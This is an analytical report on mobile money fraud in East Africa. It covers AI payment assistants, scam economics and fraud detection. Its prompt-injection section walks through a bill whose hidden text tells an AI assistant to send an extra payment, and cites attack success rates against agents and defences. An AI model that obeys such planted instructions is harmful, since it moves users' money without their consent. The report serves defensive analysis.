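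Insiders may have been involved at Pegasus too, since police arrested at least two suspects with links to the company. Dismissals elsewhere suggest that insider fraud is common. *Kenya's KCB Group fires staff over fraud as cases drop sharply* (Ndege, 2026) reports that KCB, another large Kenyan bank, dismissed 60 employees over fraud in 2025.

Judging by the known cases, insider collusion has probably cost East African financial companies more than outside hacking. These cases are biased toward collusion, because an employer can identify and dismiss a corrupt employee, while a skilled intruder abroad may never appear in any statistic. There is also a bias toward hacking, because lenders present losses as cyber threats even when investigations point to insiders, a former bank compliance officer told TechCabal.

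AI agents could make insider fraud harder to tell apart from outside attacks. A corrupt employee with a valid login but no technical skill used to need an accomplice who understood the bank's systems. An AI agent might now fill that role, and the employee could claim that someone had stolen the password.

### The assistants operators offer

Safaricom launched AI Pay, the most advanced payment assistant in the region, in its My OneApp in October 2026. The customer photographs a printed or handwritten receipt, the software finds the merchant's number and the amount and fills them in, and the customer confirms with a PIN or fingerprint (Ngugi, 2026, *Safaricom AI Pay Lets M-PESA Users Scan Receipts to Pay*). AI Pay doesn't decide whether to pay, so it isn't an AI agent as defined here.

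In June 2026 Safaricom said My OneApp would soon remind customers of recurring bills and recommend nearby merchants, according to Capital FM Kenya's *Safaricom to Introduce AI Features in My OneApp for Automated Payments* (2026). At a developer event in April, Peter Gichangi, who leads the app, had described a later version that would detect that rent is due and pay it, order breakfast where the loyalty points are best, and pick the cheaper taxi company. Khusoko quotes him as saying the current app is only the foundation for this. Safaricom doesn't appear to have given a launch date.

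MTN's assistants are more limited. Ms. Baza, its AI assistant in Rwanda, doesn't appear to make payments, and The New Times presents it as a way to narrow the digital divide. Years ago, MTN Group launched a mobile money chatbot in Ivory Coast that covered payments over WhatsApp, Facebook Messenger and SMS, according to ITWeb Africa's *MTN Group deepens FinTech influence with MoMo AI*. Chatbots of that generation mostly followed fixed menus, which left attackers little room to manipulate them.

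Outside developers have moved faster than the operators. *mpesa-mcp*, a free program on PyPI, lets AI agents such as Claude or GPT request M-PESA payments, send texts and buy airtime. It uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect AI agents to other software, and reaches M-PESA through Daraja, Safaricom's gateway for developers. A payment request makes a prompt appear on the customer's phone, where she still has to enter her PIN. Texts and airtime don't need her PIN because the developer pays for them, so a misled AI agent could run up the developer's bill.

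| Product | What it does | Who approves the payment |
|---|---|---|
| AI Pay | Reads a receipt and fills in the merchant and amount | The customer, by PIN or fingerprint |
| Planned version of My OneApp | Would pay bills such as rent by itself | Undecided, perhaps the customer in advance |
| *mpesa-mcp* | Lets an AI agent send a payment request to a phone | The phone's owner, by PIN |

Card companies are also preparing for payments by AI agents. Visa is enrolling South African banks, although most consumers don't yet trust AI agents with their money (Mazodze, 2026, *Visa lays groundwork for AI payments in South Africa*). In Kenya, Mastercard is adding card payments to WhatsApp chats (Whitehead, 2026, *Mastercard Backs WhatsApp Checkout in Kenya*). Neither project moves money out of a wallet, but both could get customers used to paying inside a conversation.

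### Hidden instructions

Prompt injection means placing instructions in text that an AI assistant will read, so that the assistant follows them as if its user had given them. The text could be in an email, a web page or a bill.

Suppose a tenant called Achieng has an AI assistant that may pay bills of up to KSh 2,000 without asking her. She sends it a photo of her KSh 800 water bill and tells it to pay. The bill has an instruction in pale grey print at the bottom for any AI assistant to send another KSh 50 to the building's caretaker. The AI model receives her request and the text of the bill together, and it has no fully reliable way to distinguish her instructions from anyone else's. If it treats the grey text as part of her request, it pays the KSh 800 and then the KSh 50.

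The operator sees two payments, both under Achieng's limit, from an assistant she allowed to pay. Nobody stole her PIN or broke into her phone. The assistant mistakenly followed instructions from the person who printed the bill, who, unlike Achieng, had no permission to direct it.

The same sentence would do little to AI Pay as Safaricom has described it, because AI Pay fills in one merchant and one amount and then waits. A forged receipt with the wrong till number is a bigger danger, and it needs no hidden instruction because the software would copy the number correctly. A code on the shop's own payment terminal is harder to forge than a paper receipt. *Safaricom’s New M-PESA Scan-to-Pay, Tap-to-Pay and AI Pay* (Bwire, 2026) describes how customers can scan such a code and check the merchant's details before they pay.

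### How often prompt injection works

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests AI agents on office, travel and banking tasks in which they read text containing planted instructions. The attacks worked against the best-performing agents in less than 25% of cases, and adding a separate program to detect the planted instructions cut that to 8%.

Attack success rates have fallen for some newer products. In *Piloting Claude for Chrome* (2025), Anthropic tested an assistant that operates a web browser, and attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without special defences and 11.2% with them. By November 2025, the company reported a rate of about 1% for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, against an attacker that adapted its wording. Anthropic was testing its own products, and a phone company that uses a cheaper model may not get the same results.

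Some defences are also weaker than their published results suggest. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked twelve published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original tests. When the researchers tailored their attacks to each defence, they beat most of them more than 90% of the time. A low success rate is therefore weak evidence that a system is secure unless the testers tried hard to break that particular system.

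Even a 1% success rate is high for attacks on payments. If a fraudster got hidden text onto 50,000 bills that assistants read, 500 wrong payments would go through unless something other than the AI model stopped them.

### Limiting what a misled assistant can do

Since no model resists every injection, the safer approach is to assume that the assistant will sometimes follow a stranger's instructions and to limit the damage. A spending limit does this most simply:

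greatest loss = assistant's daily limit × days until the customer notices

If an assistant can spend at most KSh 2,000 a day and the customer notices the fraud after three days, she can lose at most KSh 6,000. An assistant with M-PESA's full daily limit of KSh 500,000 could empty any wallet in a day. Low limits wouldn't deter a fraudster who reaches thousands of assistants at once, so the operator also needs to watch for many assistants suddenly paying the same new number.

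PIN confirmation works if it happens outside the assistant. The payment system should show the recipient's registered name and the amount, because a misled assistant could describe the payment wrongly. In Achieng's case, a second screen asking her to approve KSh 50 to a caretaker would probably make her suspicious. But people who approve ten correct payments a day may stop reading the screen, and then the PIN protects them much less. Requiring confirmation only for new recipients or unusual amounts would keep the requests rare enough that people still pay attention to them.

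Confirmation can also depend on software the operator doesn't control. According to a directory listing for *mpesa-mcp*, its payment and texting tools carry a label that prompts programs such as Claude Desktop to ask the user before going ahead. The label is only a hint, so a developer could write a program that ignores it. The PIN prompt on the customer's phone doesn't depend on the developer's program.

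Narrow permissions limit what a prompt injection can make an assistant do. An assistant that can pay only the landlord, the water company and the electricity company can't pay a caretaker, even if injected text persuades it to try. At Safaricom's April event, Henry Thuku of Visa argued for a similar limit, tying each AI agent's payment credential to one user and a defined set of transactions. Cellulant, an African payments company, offers AI agents separate tools to check a balance, verify a merchant or start a payment, according to Khusoko. A business could give a bookkeeping assistant the balance tool but not the payment tool.

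My OneApp's SIM binding doesn't help here, because a misled assistant runs on the customer's own phone, with her SIM in it.

Investigators can use logs to work out how a wrong payment happened, although logs don't prevent one. A useful log would keep the customer's request, the text the assistant read, the payment it proposed and the screen the customer saw before approving. Without the text the assistant read, an investigator would find only a valid payment to a caretaker. But keeping every bill and message an assistant reads creates a privacy problem and gives intruders more data to steal.

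### Who authorised the payment

Under Safaricom's contract, a correct PIN counts as the owner's approval. If a customer confirms a payment that AI Pay filled in from a forged receipt, the contract clearly treats it as approved, which can be harsh on the customer. This test can't be applied when an assistant pays the rent while its user sleeps, because nobody enters a PIN. It also becomes hard to tell authorised from unauthorised fraud, as defined at the start, because Achieng authorised her assistant but not the payment to the caretaker.

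My OneApp already lets customers schedule payments and share a wallet, according to Newsline's *What is My OneApp?* A scheduled payment causes little confusion if the customer chose the recipient and amount. There is more room for confusion when an AI agent reads a new bill each month and chooses the recipient, the amount or both.

Stella Muraguri, a Nairobi lawyer who spoke at the April event, argued that consent to such payments must be specific. In her view, an app should record how much the customer agreed to pay and to which account, rather than accept a general instruction to pay the electricity bill. The customer then wouldn't be responsible if the app sent the money to a random number. Her rule would protect Achieng, but it would also rule out much of what Gichangi described, since an assistant can't look for the best breakfast offer if its user has already named the restaurant and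 the price. A compromise would be to let customers approve a category of merchants and a maximum amount, but then someone has to decide who is responsible for a bad choice within those limits.

Mike Maruki of Cellulant wants cryptographic proof that an AI agent is acting for a particular user. A digital signature could show that Achieng gave her assistant permission and that the payment order came from that assistant, but not that the assistant was doing what she asked. The order for KSh 50 would carry a valid signature, just like the order for the water bill.

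The evidence may also be split among several companies. If Achieng uses an assistant from an outside AI company, the operator has the payment record, the AI company has the text the assistant read, and the water company has the original bill. To dispute KSh 50, she would need records from all three.

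## What automation changes in the cost of fraud

A scam pays only if victims send more than the calls, SIM cards and accomplices cost. AI agents make conversation cheaper in countries where wages are high. In East Africa, wages are low enough that an AI voice call can cost more than a call made by a local person. AI-written texts cost so little that phone lines become the main expense.

### A model of one contact

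A contact is one attempt to cheat one person by call or text, whether or not it succeeds. On average, it earns the fraudster:

profit per contact = *s* × *k* × *L* − *c* − *F*/*m*

- *s* is the share of contacts that end in a payment
- *k* is the share of the money the fraudster keeps after paying money mules and fees
- *L* is the amount the victim sends
- *c* is the cost of the conversation
- *F* is the cost of a usable phone line
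- *m* is the number of contacts he makes before the operator blocks that line

Suppose, for illustration, that one contact in 200 (*s* = 0.5%) sends $40, the fraudster keeps 60% of it, and a phone line costs $1. Each contact then brings in 12 cents on average.

| Illustrative case | Income | Conversation | Phone line | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human caller, line lasts 50 contacts | $0.12 | $0.17 | $0.02 | −$0.07 |
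| AI agent, line lasts 50 contacts | $0.12 | $0.02 | $0.02 | +$0.08 |
| AI agent, line lasts 5 contacts | $0.12 | $0.02 | $0.20 | −$0.10 |

A human caller would lose money on this scam even if phone lines were free. Automation makes it profitable, but the AI agent only breaks even when each line lasts ten contacts, so blocking lines sooner than that makes the scam lose money again.

The same formula gives the smallest theft worth attempting, which is (*c* + *F*/*m*) ÷ (*s* × *k*). If each line lasts 50 contacts, that is $63 for the human caller and $13 for the AI agent. The average mobile money transaction in East Africa is about $13, so on these numbers automation would expose many people whose balances were previously too small to be worth stealing.

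The 0.5% success rate is the weakest input. It is a guess, because the experiments described earlier measured clicks and disclosure of secrets, not mobile money payments. Better figures exist for the cost of the conversation.

### What a conversation costs in 2026

Generating the text of a scam costs very little. In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, Squire (2026) had ten AI models play both the buyers and a seller who offers free furniture but asks for a delivery fee in advance. All 1,200 conversations cost $18.12, or about 1.5 cents per conversation and 2.5 cents per payment. With four of the cheaper models, the cost was under half a cent per payment.

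The buyers in the experiment were AI models, so it can't show how often people would pay, but its cost figures are more useful. Most successful conversations took only three or four turns. Real people may take longer to persuade, but a conversation ten times as expensive would still cost less than 5 cents on the cheaper models. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* reports a similarly low cost, 0.2 to 0.4 cents, for generating a single personalised email. The operator could easily charge more than that to send a text.

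Voice costs much more than text. In August 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) listed the voice model with the highest task success rate at $4.80 an hour, and GPT-Realtime-2.1 High at $10.75. Deepgram (2026), which sells voice AI, advertises prices from 5 cents a minute. The 2 cents in the example would buy at most 24 seconds at that price, so the figure fits a text conversation much better than a call.

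Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* lists one voice model at 3.3 cents per hour of input audio, but the model's replies cost extra.

There is no good published figure for what a scam caller earns in East Africa. A rough substitute is the income of the average cash agent in Annan's Ghanaian study, about $2 a day, or 25 cents an hour over an eight-hour day. For richer countries, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* uses average hourly wages of $5.47 in Russia and $34.55 in the United States.

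The next table applies these prices to a two-minute contact, with the same illustrative income of 12 cents and line cost of 2 cents. Everyone is assumed to be equally persuasive.

| Who or what holds the conversation | Cost of conversation (cents) | Profit per contact (cents) |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap AI model, by text | 0.5 | +9.5 |
| Person earning $2 a day | 0.8 | +9.2 |
| Voice AI at Deepgram's lowest advertised price | 10 | 0 |
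| Voice AI at $4.80 an hour | 16 | −6 |
| Person on the average Russian wage | 18 | −8 |
| Voice AI at $10.75 an hour | 36 | −26 |
| Person on the average US wage | 115 | −105 |

The first example put the cost of a human caller at 17 cents a contact, which assumes a wage close to a Russian worker's. A caller who accepts what a Ghanaian shopkeeper earns costs about a twelfth as much as the cheapest of these voice services.

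That comparison slightly understates the cost of a human caller, who also spends time on calls nobody answers and may want extra pay for the risk of arrest. But Deepgram would be cheaper only if he expected more than $24 a day. Voice AI that understands Luganda well may also cost more than a general English service.

### Who saves most from automation

In the spear-phishing study's economic model, the savings from automation depend on wages. The model assumes that a human expert needs 30 minutes to research a target and write an email, while a person using the AI tool needs one minute and about 5 cents of computing and other costs. On those assumptions, the tool saves about $16.70 per email at US wages and $2.60 at Russian wages. At a wage of 25 cents an hour, it would save 8 cents.

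The researchers also estimated hourly profit after subtracting what the fraudster could have earned in an ordinary job. In their middle scenario, a human expert in the United States ends up $31 an hour worse off than in a job without the AI tool, and $66 better off with it. At Russian wages, the expert ends up $2 an hour worse off without the tool and $95 better off with it.

Those profits are probably too high. The model assumes that clicks lead to payments as often as they do in legitimate marketing, and it leaves out the time needed to turn a click into money and the cost of paying money mules. It does include $16,120 for building the AI tool, so a fraudster needs between about 2,900 and 54,000 targets to break even. AI models can now write much of that software, so the number of targets needed is likely to be lower today.

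Automation may therefore change mobile money fraud most for fraudsters outside the region. Someone who could earn $5 an hour elsewhere had little reason to spend time on a $13 balance in Kampala, but a text-based AI agent saves most of that time. They would still need Ugandan phone lines and people to receive the money, which a local gang can find more easily.

Automation would save a local gang less money, but it could help the gang grow faster. Software lets the gang contact more people without hiring callers, and no gang could go from ten callers to a thousand in a week.

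### Which step limits growth

Suppose a gang uses AI agents to text 100,000 people a day, and the success rate and the amounts victims send are the same as before. Five hundred people pay, and the gang takes in $20,000, or about KSh 2.6 million. The conversations cost no more than $500.

At 50 contacts per line, the gang also needs 2,000 phone lines a day. The 5,000 SIM cards that police seized in western Kenya in 2025 would last two and a half days. By comparison, six M-PESA wallets could hold a day's takings, and withdrawing the money would take 16 visits to shops with as much cash as the one in Katangi. Scams that take small sums from many people are likely to run out of phone lines well before they run out of places to withdraw cash. Withdrawal is a bigger constraint in a theft like the Pegasus breach, in which a few people suddenly have millions to move.

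A phone line may also cost more than the $1 assumed. The Safaricom customer in South Carolina paid KSh 200 (about $1.50) just for a replacement card, and a fraudster also needs a line registered in a name that doesn't lead to him. At $5 a line, the line cost rises to 10 cents a contact, and an AI agent working by text would make only 1.5 cents a contact.

Fraudsters can get around the shortage of lines in several ways. Advertisements, such as the fake Safaricom videos, bring victims to the fraudster, so one line can reach many more of them before anyone complains. Messaging apps spread the cost of a number over more conversations if the account stays open. Other fraudsters use phone farms, racks of handsets controlled by one person. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) reports much more discussion of phone farms on cybercrime forums after January 2026, as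 a way around technology companies' limits on devices. This suggests that people who had automated the rest of their work were already having trouble getting phones and accounts.

Money mules are a less obvious limit. In this example, a text-based AI agent could still break even if mules and fees took seven-eighths of the stolen money. The fraudster could therefore afford to pay mules more, but higher pay might not attract enough reliable ones, since an offer of half the money does little to reassure someone who fears arrest.

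Forum discussions support the idea that AI helps least with these later steps. *All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026) examined about 68,000 posts and 305,000 comments on Dread, an English-language dark web forum, and sorted nine fraud communities into six stages, from technical skills to laundering. Users often discussed generative AI in the communities that share knowledge, but rarely in those concerned with carrying out fraud and extracting the money. Dread's users may not resemble mobile money fraudsters, and people may not have found a use for AI in laundering yet. But Hughes and colleagues also found no market for AI services that handle cashing out on the forums they studied.

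The supply of people who can be deceived is limited too. As scams multiply, customers become warier and the success rate falls. Forum users said this was happening to romance scams, and that some potential victims now preferred to talk to chatbots. But in the example, a text-based AI agent would still break even if its success rate fell to 0.1%, about a fifth of the assumed rate. Wariness alone might therefore not stop the growth in scams until customers had received many more scam messages.

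Defenders can also waste a fraudster's time with AI agents that pretend to be victims, as *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026) describes. A human caller loses an hour he could have spent on someone else, but if the fraudster uses a text-based AI agent, the conversation costs him less than a cent. Fake victims may be more useful for getting the fraudster to reveal his receiving wallets, since those are harder for him to replace.

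### The claim that AI makes fraud 4.5 times as profitable

INTERPOL made this claim in a March 2026 press release without giving a source, but its *Global Financial Fraud Threat Assessment* (2026) cites in a footnote a blog post by Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments.

Chainalysis studied only cryptocurrency scams. Burns Koven (2026) explained the comparison to a US Senate committee in *Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven*. Some scam operations had made visible cryptocurrency payments to Chinese sellers of AI tools, such as face-swapping software. Those operations took in an average of $3.2 million each, about 4.5 times the $719,000 average for operations with no visible payment of this kind.

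Both amounts are revenue. Calculating profit would require knowing what each operation spent on staff, software and laundering, which Chainalysis did not report. Infosecurity Magazine's *Impersonation Fraud Drives Record $17bn in Crypto Losses* correctly described the result as 4.5 times more revenue, but INTERPOL called it profit two months later.

The comparison also doesn't show that AI caused the difference. A large operation has more money to spend on tools, and it leaves more payments in which Chainalysis might find a link to an AI seller. Burns Koven's other figures make it more likely that size explains the difference. Scams that bought phishing kits (ready-made packages for imitating a company's website) were "688 times more effective in dollar terms" than regular scams, and those that bought social media accounts in bulk were 238 times more effective. Buying accounts can't plausibly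 multiply a scam's income by 238, so it is much more likely that large operations are the ones that buy them, and the same may be true of AI.

One bias, however, would make the measured gap too small if AI does raise revenue. Burns Koven noted that many scams buy AI tools through ordinary payment channels, which Chainalysis can't see, so some of the operations counted as AI-free used AI.

Scam operations linked to AI sellers received 35.1 transfers a day on average, compared with 3.89 for the rest. The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud* concludes that AI helped these operations reach more people and persuade a larger share of them to pay. The transfer counts can't separate these two effects, because nobody counted the people who received a message and didn't pay.

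Chainalysis could produce a better estimate from its own records. It could measure how each operation's revenue changed after its first payment to an AI seller, then compare that with the change over the same months at similar operations that made no such payment. Even a sound result might not apply to M-PESA, because cryptocurrency scam payments are much larger. The average in 2025 was $2,764, according to Infosecurity Magazine, about 70 times the $40 in the example and most of what a single M-PESA wallet may hold.

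### The case for a large rise

INTERPOL expects fraud to increase significantly over the next three to five years, mainly because AI tools are becoming more available and fraud is easy to get into. The projection draws on member countries' assessments of their own future, so it summarizes police opinion rather than extrapolating from a measured trend.

The economic argument is stronger. Squire assumes that the cost of talking to victims has traditionally limited online fraud, and The Next Web argues that AI has removed this limit. In the romance-baiting operations that Gressel and colleagues studied, befriending victims took up most of the labour, which fits this account. If labour was the limit, cheap conversation should lead to many more attempts.

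Automation saves the most labour in scams that need hours of conversation per victim. A "sent by mistake" call takes minutes, and the fraudster can find the next victim by dialling the next number, so labour was probably a smaller part of its cost even before automation.

Reported US losses from cyber-enabled crime rose 26% in 2025 to $20.9 billion, according to *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting*. Sundriyal and colleagues cite the FBI's count of more than 22,000 complaints involving AI, with losses of $893 million, or about 4% of the total. Even if all of those losses were new, they would account for only about a fifth of the year's increase. AI's true share is probably higher, since victims often can't tell that AI was involved.

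### The case for a modest rise

Hughes and colleagues make the fullest case for a modest rise. They drew on a collection of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels, and followed discussions up to mid-2026. They found that fraudsters had adopted AI mainly for work they had already automated, such as running fake social media accounts and filling websites with text to attract advertising. They saw few signs that AI had changed how most cybercrime businesses work, and their main advice to governments is "don't panic".

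Their explanation is that conversation and code are only part of a criminal business. Fraudsters also have to keep accounts open, manage customers and move money, and competitors soon copy any method that works. Determined users can get past AI companies' safeguards, but doing so takes extra work. After 2024, forum users complained that it was hard to find a workaround that lasted more than a week.

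The study is better evidence about small-time cybercriminals than about the people most able to run a large scam. Anyone can join the forums it covers, and according to the study, they gave little direct insight into AI's use in commercial fraud, which seemed to belong to more professional groups. A gang that had successfully automated its calls would have good reason not to discuss it on an open forum.

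For East African mobile money, a modest rise in fraud seems more likely in the near term than a large one. Fraudsters can already hire local callers cheaply, AI voice calls are costly, and each batch of texts uses up registered phone lines. If fraudsters found a cheap way to keep those lines open, fraud would quickly rise further, because the rest of each text conversation costs them almost nothing.

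### Data that would separate the two

If conversation was the limit on fraud, the number of thefts should grow quickly once AI removes that limit. If phone lines or money mules are the limit, fraudsters with cheap AI will compete for them and push up their price.

| What to measure | If conversation was the limit | If phone lines or mules are the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Scam calls and texts per customer | Rise sharply | Rise, then level off |
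| Illegal price of a registered SIM card | Changes little | Rises if lines are scarce |
| Share of the money that mules keep | Changes little | Rises if mules are scarce |
| Average amount stolen | Falls as small balances become worth taking | Holds steady or rises as fraudsters save lines for richer targets |

Police could collect black-market prices from arrested suspects and seized phones, and a repeated household survey could measure fraudulent calls and losses. Operators already have the records needed to estimate *m*, the number of people a fraudulent line contacts before the operator blocks it. If Safaricom published *m* each quarter, outsiders could see whether blocking was keeping pace with automation. In the example, cutting *m* from 50 to 5 raises the fraudster's cost by 18 cents a contact, which is more than he gains by replacing the human caller with an AI agent.

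## How operators detect fraud, and what AI-run fraud does to detection

An operator can block a fraudulent phone line after five contacts instead of fifty only if it detects the fraud that quickly. M-PESA handles about 1,470 transactions a second on average, according to Techweez's *Safaricom Detected 1.25 Billion Cyberattack Attempts in 2026* (2026), so software has to make nearly all the decisions. Operators can combine four detection methods, all of which work better against a thief who has taken over a wallet than against a caller who persuades its owner to pay.

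### Fixed rules and speed limits

A fixed rule checks whether a payment is within a preset limit, using simple facts such as the amount, the age of the wallet and the number of payments in the past hour. If it isn't, the operator blocks the payment or sends it to an analyst. A speed limit is a rule that counts events. For example, it might stop any wallet that pays more than ten new numbers in an hour.

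Rules catch thieves who move a lot of money or move it very fast. They miss anyone who stays under the limit, including most scam victims, who send ordinary amounts once. Rules are easy to explain to a customer or a regulator, but they can wrongly flag a great many legitimate transactions or customers as fraudulent (false positives).

*Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (Nahimana and Gaba, 2026) tested two simple rules on 1.43 million synthetic transactions, about 1,700 of which were money laundering. Despite the title, the data did not come from Rwanda. The rules flagged very large amounts and payments between banks in different countries. They caught 525 laundering transactions and wrongly flagged 151,939 legitimate ones, so about one flag in 290 was correct.

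### Models that learn from past fraud

A learned model derives its rules from past payments that investigators have labelled as fraudulent or honest. It can use the amount, the hour, the type of payment and recent activity on the account to produce a fraud score, usually between 0 and 1. Nahimana and Gaba suggest taking no action below 0.10, making a quick check from 0.10 to 0.60, opening a case from 0.60 to 0.95 and escalating anything higher.

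Many of these models use gradient boosting, which builds hundreds of small decision trees in sequence, each correcting errors of the trees before it. Such a model might flag a KSh 9,000 payment sent at 3 a.m. from a wallet opened yesterday, but not the same amount sent at noon from an old wallet. *Machine Learning-Based Detection of Mobile Money Scan Messages in Ghana* (2026) cites earlier work in which gradient boosting was particularly good at detecting "smurfing", the splitting of a large sum into many small payments. Storchi reports that Airtel Money Rwanda trains models on past fraud cases.

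Machine-learning models catch new cases of known frauds but tend to miss new kinds. In Nahimana and Gaba's test, a gradient boosting model raised 72 alarms, 64 of them correct, but missed 1,633 laundering transactions, or 96% of the total.

That comparison exaggerates the model's advantage over the rules, which was about twofold, not a thousandfold. The researchers set the model's threshold so that about nine in ten alarms would be right, while the rules had no such setting. A fairer test would let the model raise more alarms. If analysts had checked the 5% of transactions that the model scored highest, they would have found 34% of the laundering. The rules found 31% and raised more than twice as many alarms.

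The paper also concludes that the model reliably caught large laundering transactions, but its own counts contradict this. The model missed 51 laundering transactions of 50,000 units or more and caught only 64 of any size, so it caught at most 56% of the large ones.

### A customer's own habits

The third method compares a payment with what the same customer usually does. For amounts, a simple version is:

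unusualness = (amount − customer's average amount) ÷ standard deviation of her amounts

The standard deviation measures how much her payments normally vary. If she sends KSh 1,500 on average with a standard deviation of KSh 500, a payment of KSh 2,500 scores 2 and a payment of KSh 40,000 scores 77. Software can make similar comparisons for the time of day, the recipient and the handset, then combine them into one score. Storchi reports that M-PESA uses AI to flag transactions that are unusual for a customer.

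This method needs no past fraud cases, so it can catch new techniques. It works well against account takeover, because a thief rarely knows the owner's habits and has to hurry. It doesn't work on new wallets, and it misses scams in which the owner sends a normal amount at a normal time. It also raises false alarms when the owner pays school fees or contributes to a funeral.

Recent behaviour also helps learned models detect fraud. When Nahimana and Gaba removed it from their model's inputs, the model's score for ranking laundering above honest payments fell by a third. But software that only looked for unusual transactions did poorly, because most unusual payments are honest. At about one alarm per 10,000 transactions, 27% of alarms were correct for the best of three such programs and less than 1% for the worst.

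### Links between accounts

The fourth method treats accounts as points in a network, or graph, connected by links such as payments, a shared handset or a shared ID number. It can identify a suspicious group of accounts or produce a number for a learned model to use, such as how many different people have paid a wallet. This method catches money mules and groups of false accounts. In the Fuliza fraud, for instance, thousands of lines may have shared the same few registration handsets.

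Sharma (2026), in *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection*, planted 40 fraud rings in simulated mobile money data, each with five accounts and six fraudulent transfers. A learned model that used links caught all 39 planted transfers in the test data, while the same model without links caught 30. The test was easier than real detection because the model had usually seen other transfers from the same rings during training. On the fraud already in the data, adding links reduced the share caught from 89.2% to 88.4%.

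Links between accounts can mislead when a family shares a phone or one person collects money for a savings group. An operator can also find links only within its own records. Nahimana and Gaba write that linking accounts across MTN, Airtel and banks in enough detail isn't currently feasible, technically or legally.

| Method | A thief empties a wallet after a SIM swap | A wallet collects money from 80 victims | A victim sends KSh 1,500 to a scammer |
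|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Caught if he breaks a limit | Caught if a rule counts payments received | Missed |
| Learned model | Often caught | Often caught if past cases looked similar | Mostly missed |
| Customer's own habits | Often caught | Caught only if the wallet has a history | Mostly missed |
| Links between accounts | Caught if the receiving wallet is already suspect | Often caught | Caught if earlier victims paid the same wallet |

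### Why most alarms are false

Fraud is so rare among mobile money payments that even an accurate detector can be wrong most of the time. The share of alarms that are right depends on three numbers:

share of alarms that are right = (*f* × *c*) ÷ (*f* × *c* + (1 − *f*) × *w*)

Here *f* is the share of transactions that are fraudulent, *c* is the share of fraud the detector catches, and *w* is the share of honest transactions it wrongly flags.

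Suppose 1 transaction in 10,000 is fraudulent, and the detector catches 94% of fraud but wrongly flags 1% of honest transactions. For every 10,000 transactions, it catches 0.94 frauds on average and flags about 100 honest transactions, so only 0.9% of the transactions it flags are fraudulent. If it wrongly flagged 0.01% of honest transactions instead, that share would rise to about 48%.

A 1% false-alarm rate across East Africa's 61 billion transactions a year means about 1.7 million false alarms a day. The next table shows the effect on M-PESA alone, which averages 127 million transactions a day. It uses Nahimana and Gaba's assumption that an analyst spends 20 minutes on each alarm and six hours a day on alarms.

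| Honest transactions wrongly flagged | Alarms that are right | False alarms a day | Analysts needed to check every alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9% | 1.27 million | 71,000 |
| 0.1% | 8.6% | 127,000 | 7,700 |
| 0.01% | 48% | 12,700 | 1,400 |

Even the most accurate detector in the table would raise more alarms than a thousand analysts could review. An operator therefore has to handle most alarms automatically, by blocking the payment, delaying it or asking the customer to confirm it.

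The assumed fraud rate of 1 in 10,000 is plausible for Kenya, but very uncertain. If each of the 3.1 million yearly victims estimated earlier made one payment to a fraudster, about 1 in 15,000 M-PESA transactions would be fraudulent. Njaaga reports KSh 1.09 billion in losses, which at KSh 4,000 per theft would be about 270,000 payments, or only 1 in 156,000 transactions. At that rate, only about 6% of alarms from the best detector in the table would be correct.

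Small payments make the problem worse. Few are worth stealing, so they add false alarms without adding much fraud. The number of M-PESA transactions grew by 25% in the year to March 2026, but their value grew by only 9%. Techweez attributes the gap to free payments of up to KSh 200, which made up more than a third of all transactions. An operator could apply fewer checks to these payments and still limit how quickly they can be sent. That limit would slow a thief, who would need 5,000 transfers of KSh 100 to move KSh 500,000.

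### The claim that AI stops 94% of fraud

In October 2026, Safaricom's chief executive, Peter Ndegwa, said at its annual cybersecurity summit that the company uses AI to prevent 94% of attempted fraud in real time (Whitehead, 2026, *Safaricom Says AI Blocks 94% of Fraud*). Wakoba (2026), in *How Safaricom Is Tackling Cyber Threats to Protect Transactions*, describes the figure as Ndegwa's own assessment and does not define an attempt.

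An attempt could be a payment, a login, a SIM replacement request or something broader. Safaricom also counted 1.25 billion attempted cyberattacks in 2026, according to Techweez's headline. If the 94% includes automated attacks on Safaricom's network, customers can learn little from it about their risk from a scam call.

Even if an attempt means a fraudulent payment, the calculation needs a number that Safaricom can't fully know:

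share prevented = fraud stopped ÷ (fraud stopped + fraud that succeeded)

Operators learn about much of the successful fraud through complaints. Suppose Safaricom stops 94 fraudulent payments and hears about six that went through, so it appears to have prevented 94% of the fraud. If only one victim in ten complains, 60 payments went through, and the true share prevented is 94 out of 154, or 61%.

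The amount of fraud stopped is also uncertain, because some blocked payments were legitimate. If only half of the 94 blocked payments were fraudulent, Safaricom prevented 47 of 107 frauds, or 44%. These inputs are illustrative, but they show that the same records could support a claim of 94% or of less than 50%.

The claim also lacks a false-alarm rate, which matters because an operator could prevent 100% of attempted payment fraud by blocking every payment. It is unclear whether the figure covers theft by employees. Wakoba reports that Safaricom dismissed 118 staff over fraud in the year to March 2026.

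If the 94% refers to money, and the KSh 1.09 billion in losses that Njaaga reports is the 6% that got through, operators stopped about KSh 17 billion in eleven months. That is possible, but no one can confirm it unless Safaricom publishes the amount it stopped and how much of that was legitimate. The 94% is easier to believe for account takeovers, which look unusual, than for payments that customers make themselves.

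Safaricom said earlier that joint controls and awareness campaigns with Kenyan banks had cut certain types of fraud by as much as 90% over four years, according to Tech-ish. This claim has a similar problem, because 90% is the maximum for only some types of fraud, so other reductions may have been much smaller.

### PaySim

Operators rarely release transaction records because these records contain private financial information. Lopez-Rojas, Elmir and Axelsson (2016) built PaySim, a simulator that generates artificial mobile money transactions for researchers to use. The transactions resemble a real dataset from a service in an African country.

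The public version of PaySim contains 6,362,620 transactions over about 30 days, of which 8,213 are fraudulent. That is about 1 in 775, or 13 times the rate assumed above. As *Follow the Trail* describes, the simulated fraudster takes over a customer's account, transfers the money to another account and cashes it out. PaySim does not simulate scams in which a customer gets a call about a prize and pays a fee.

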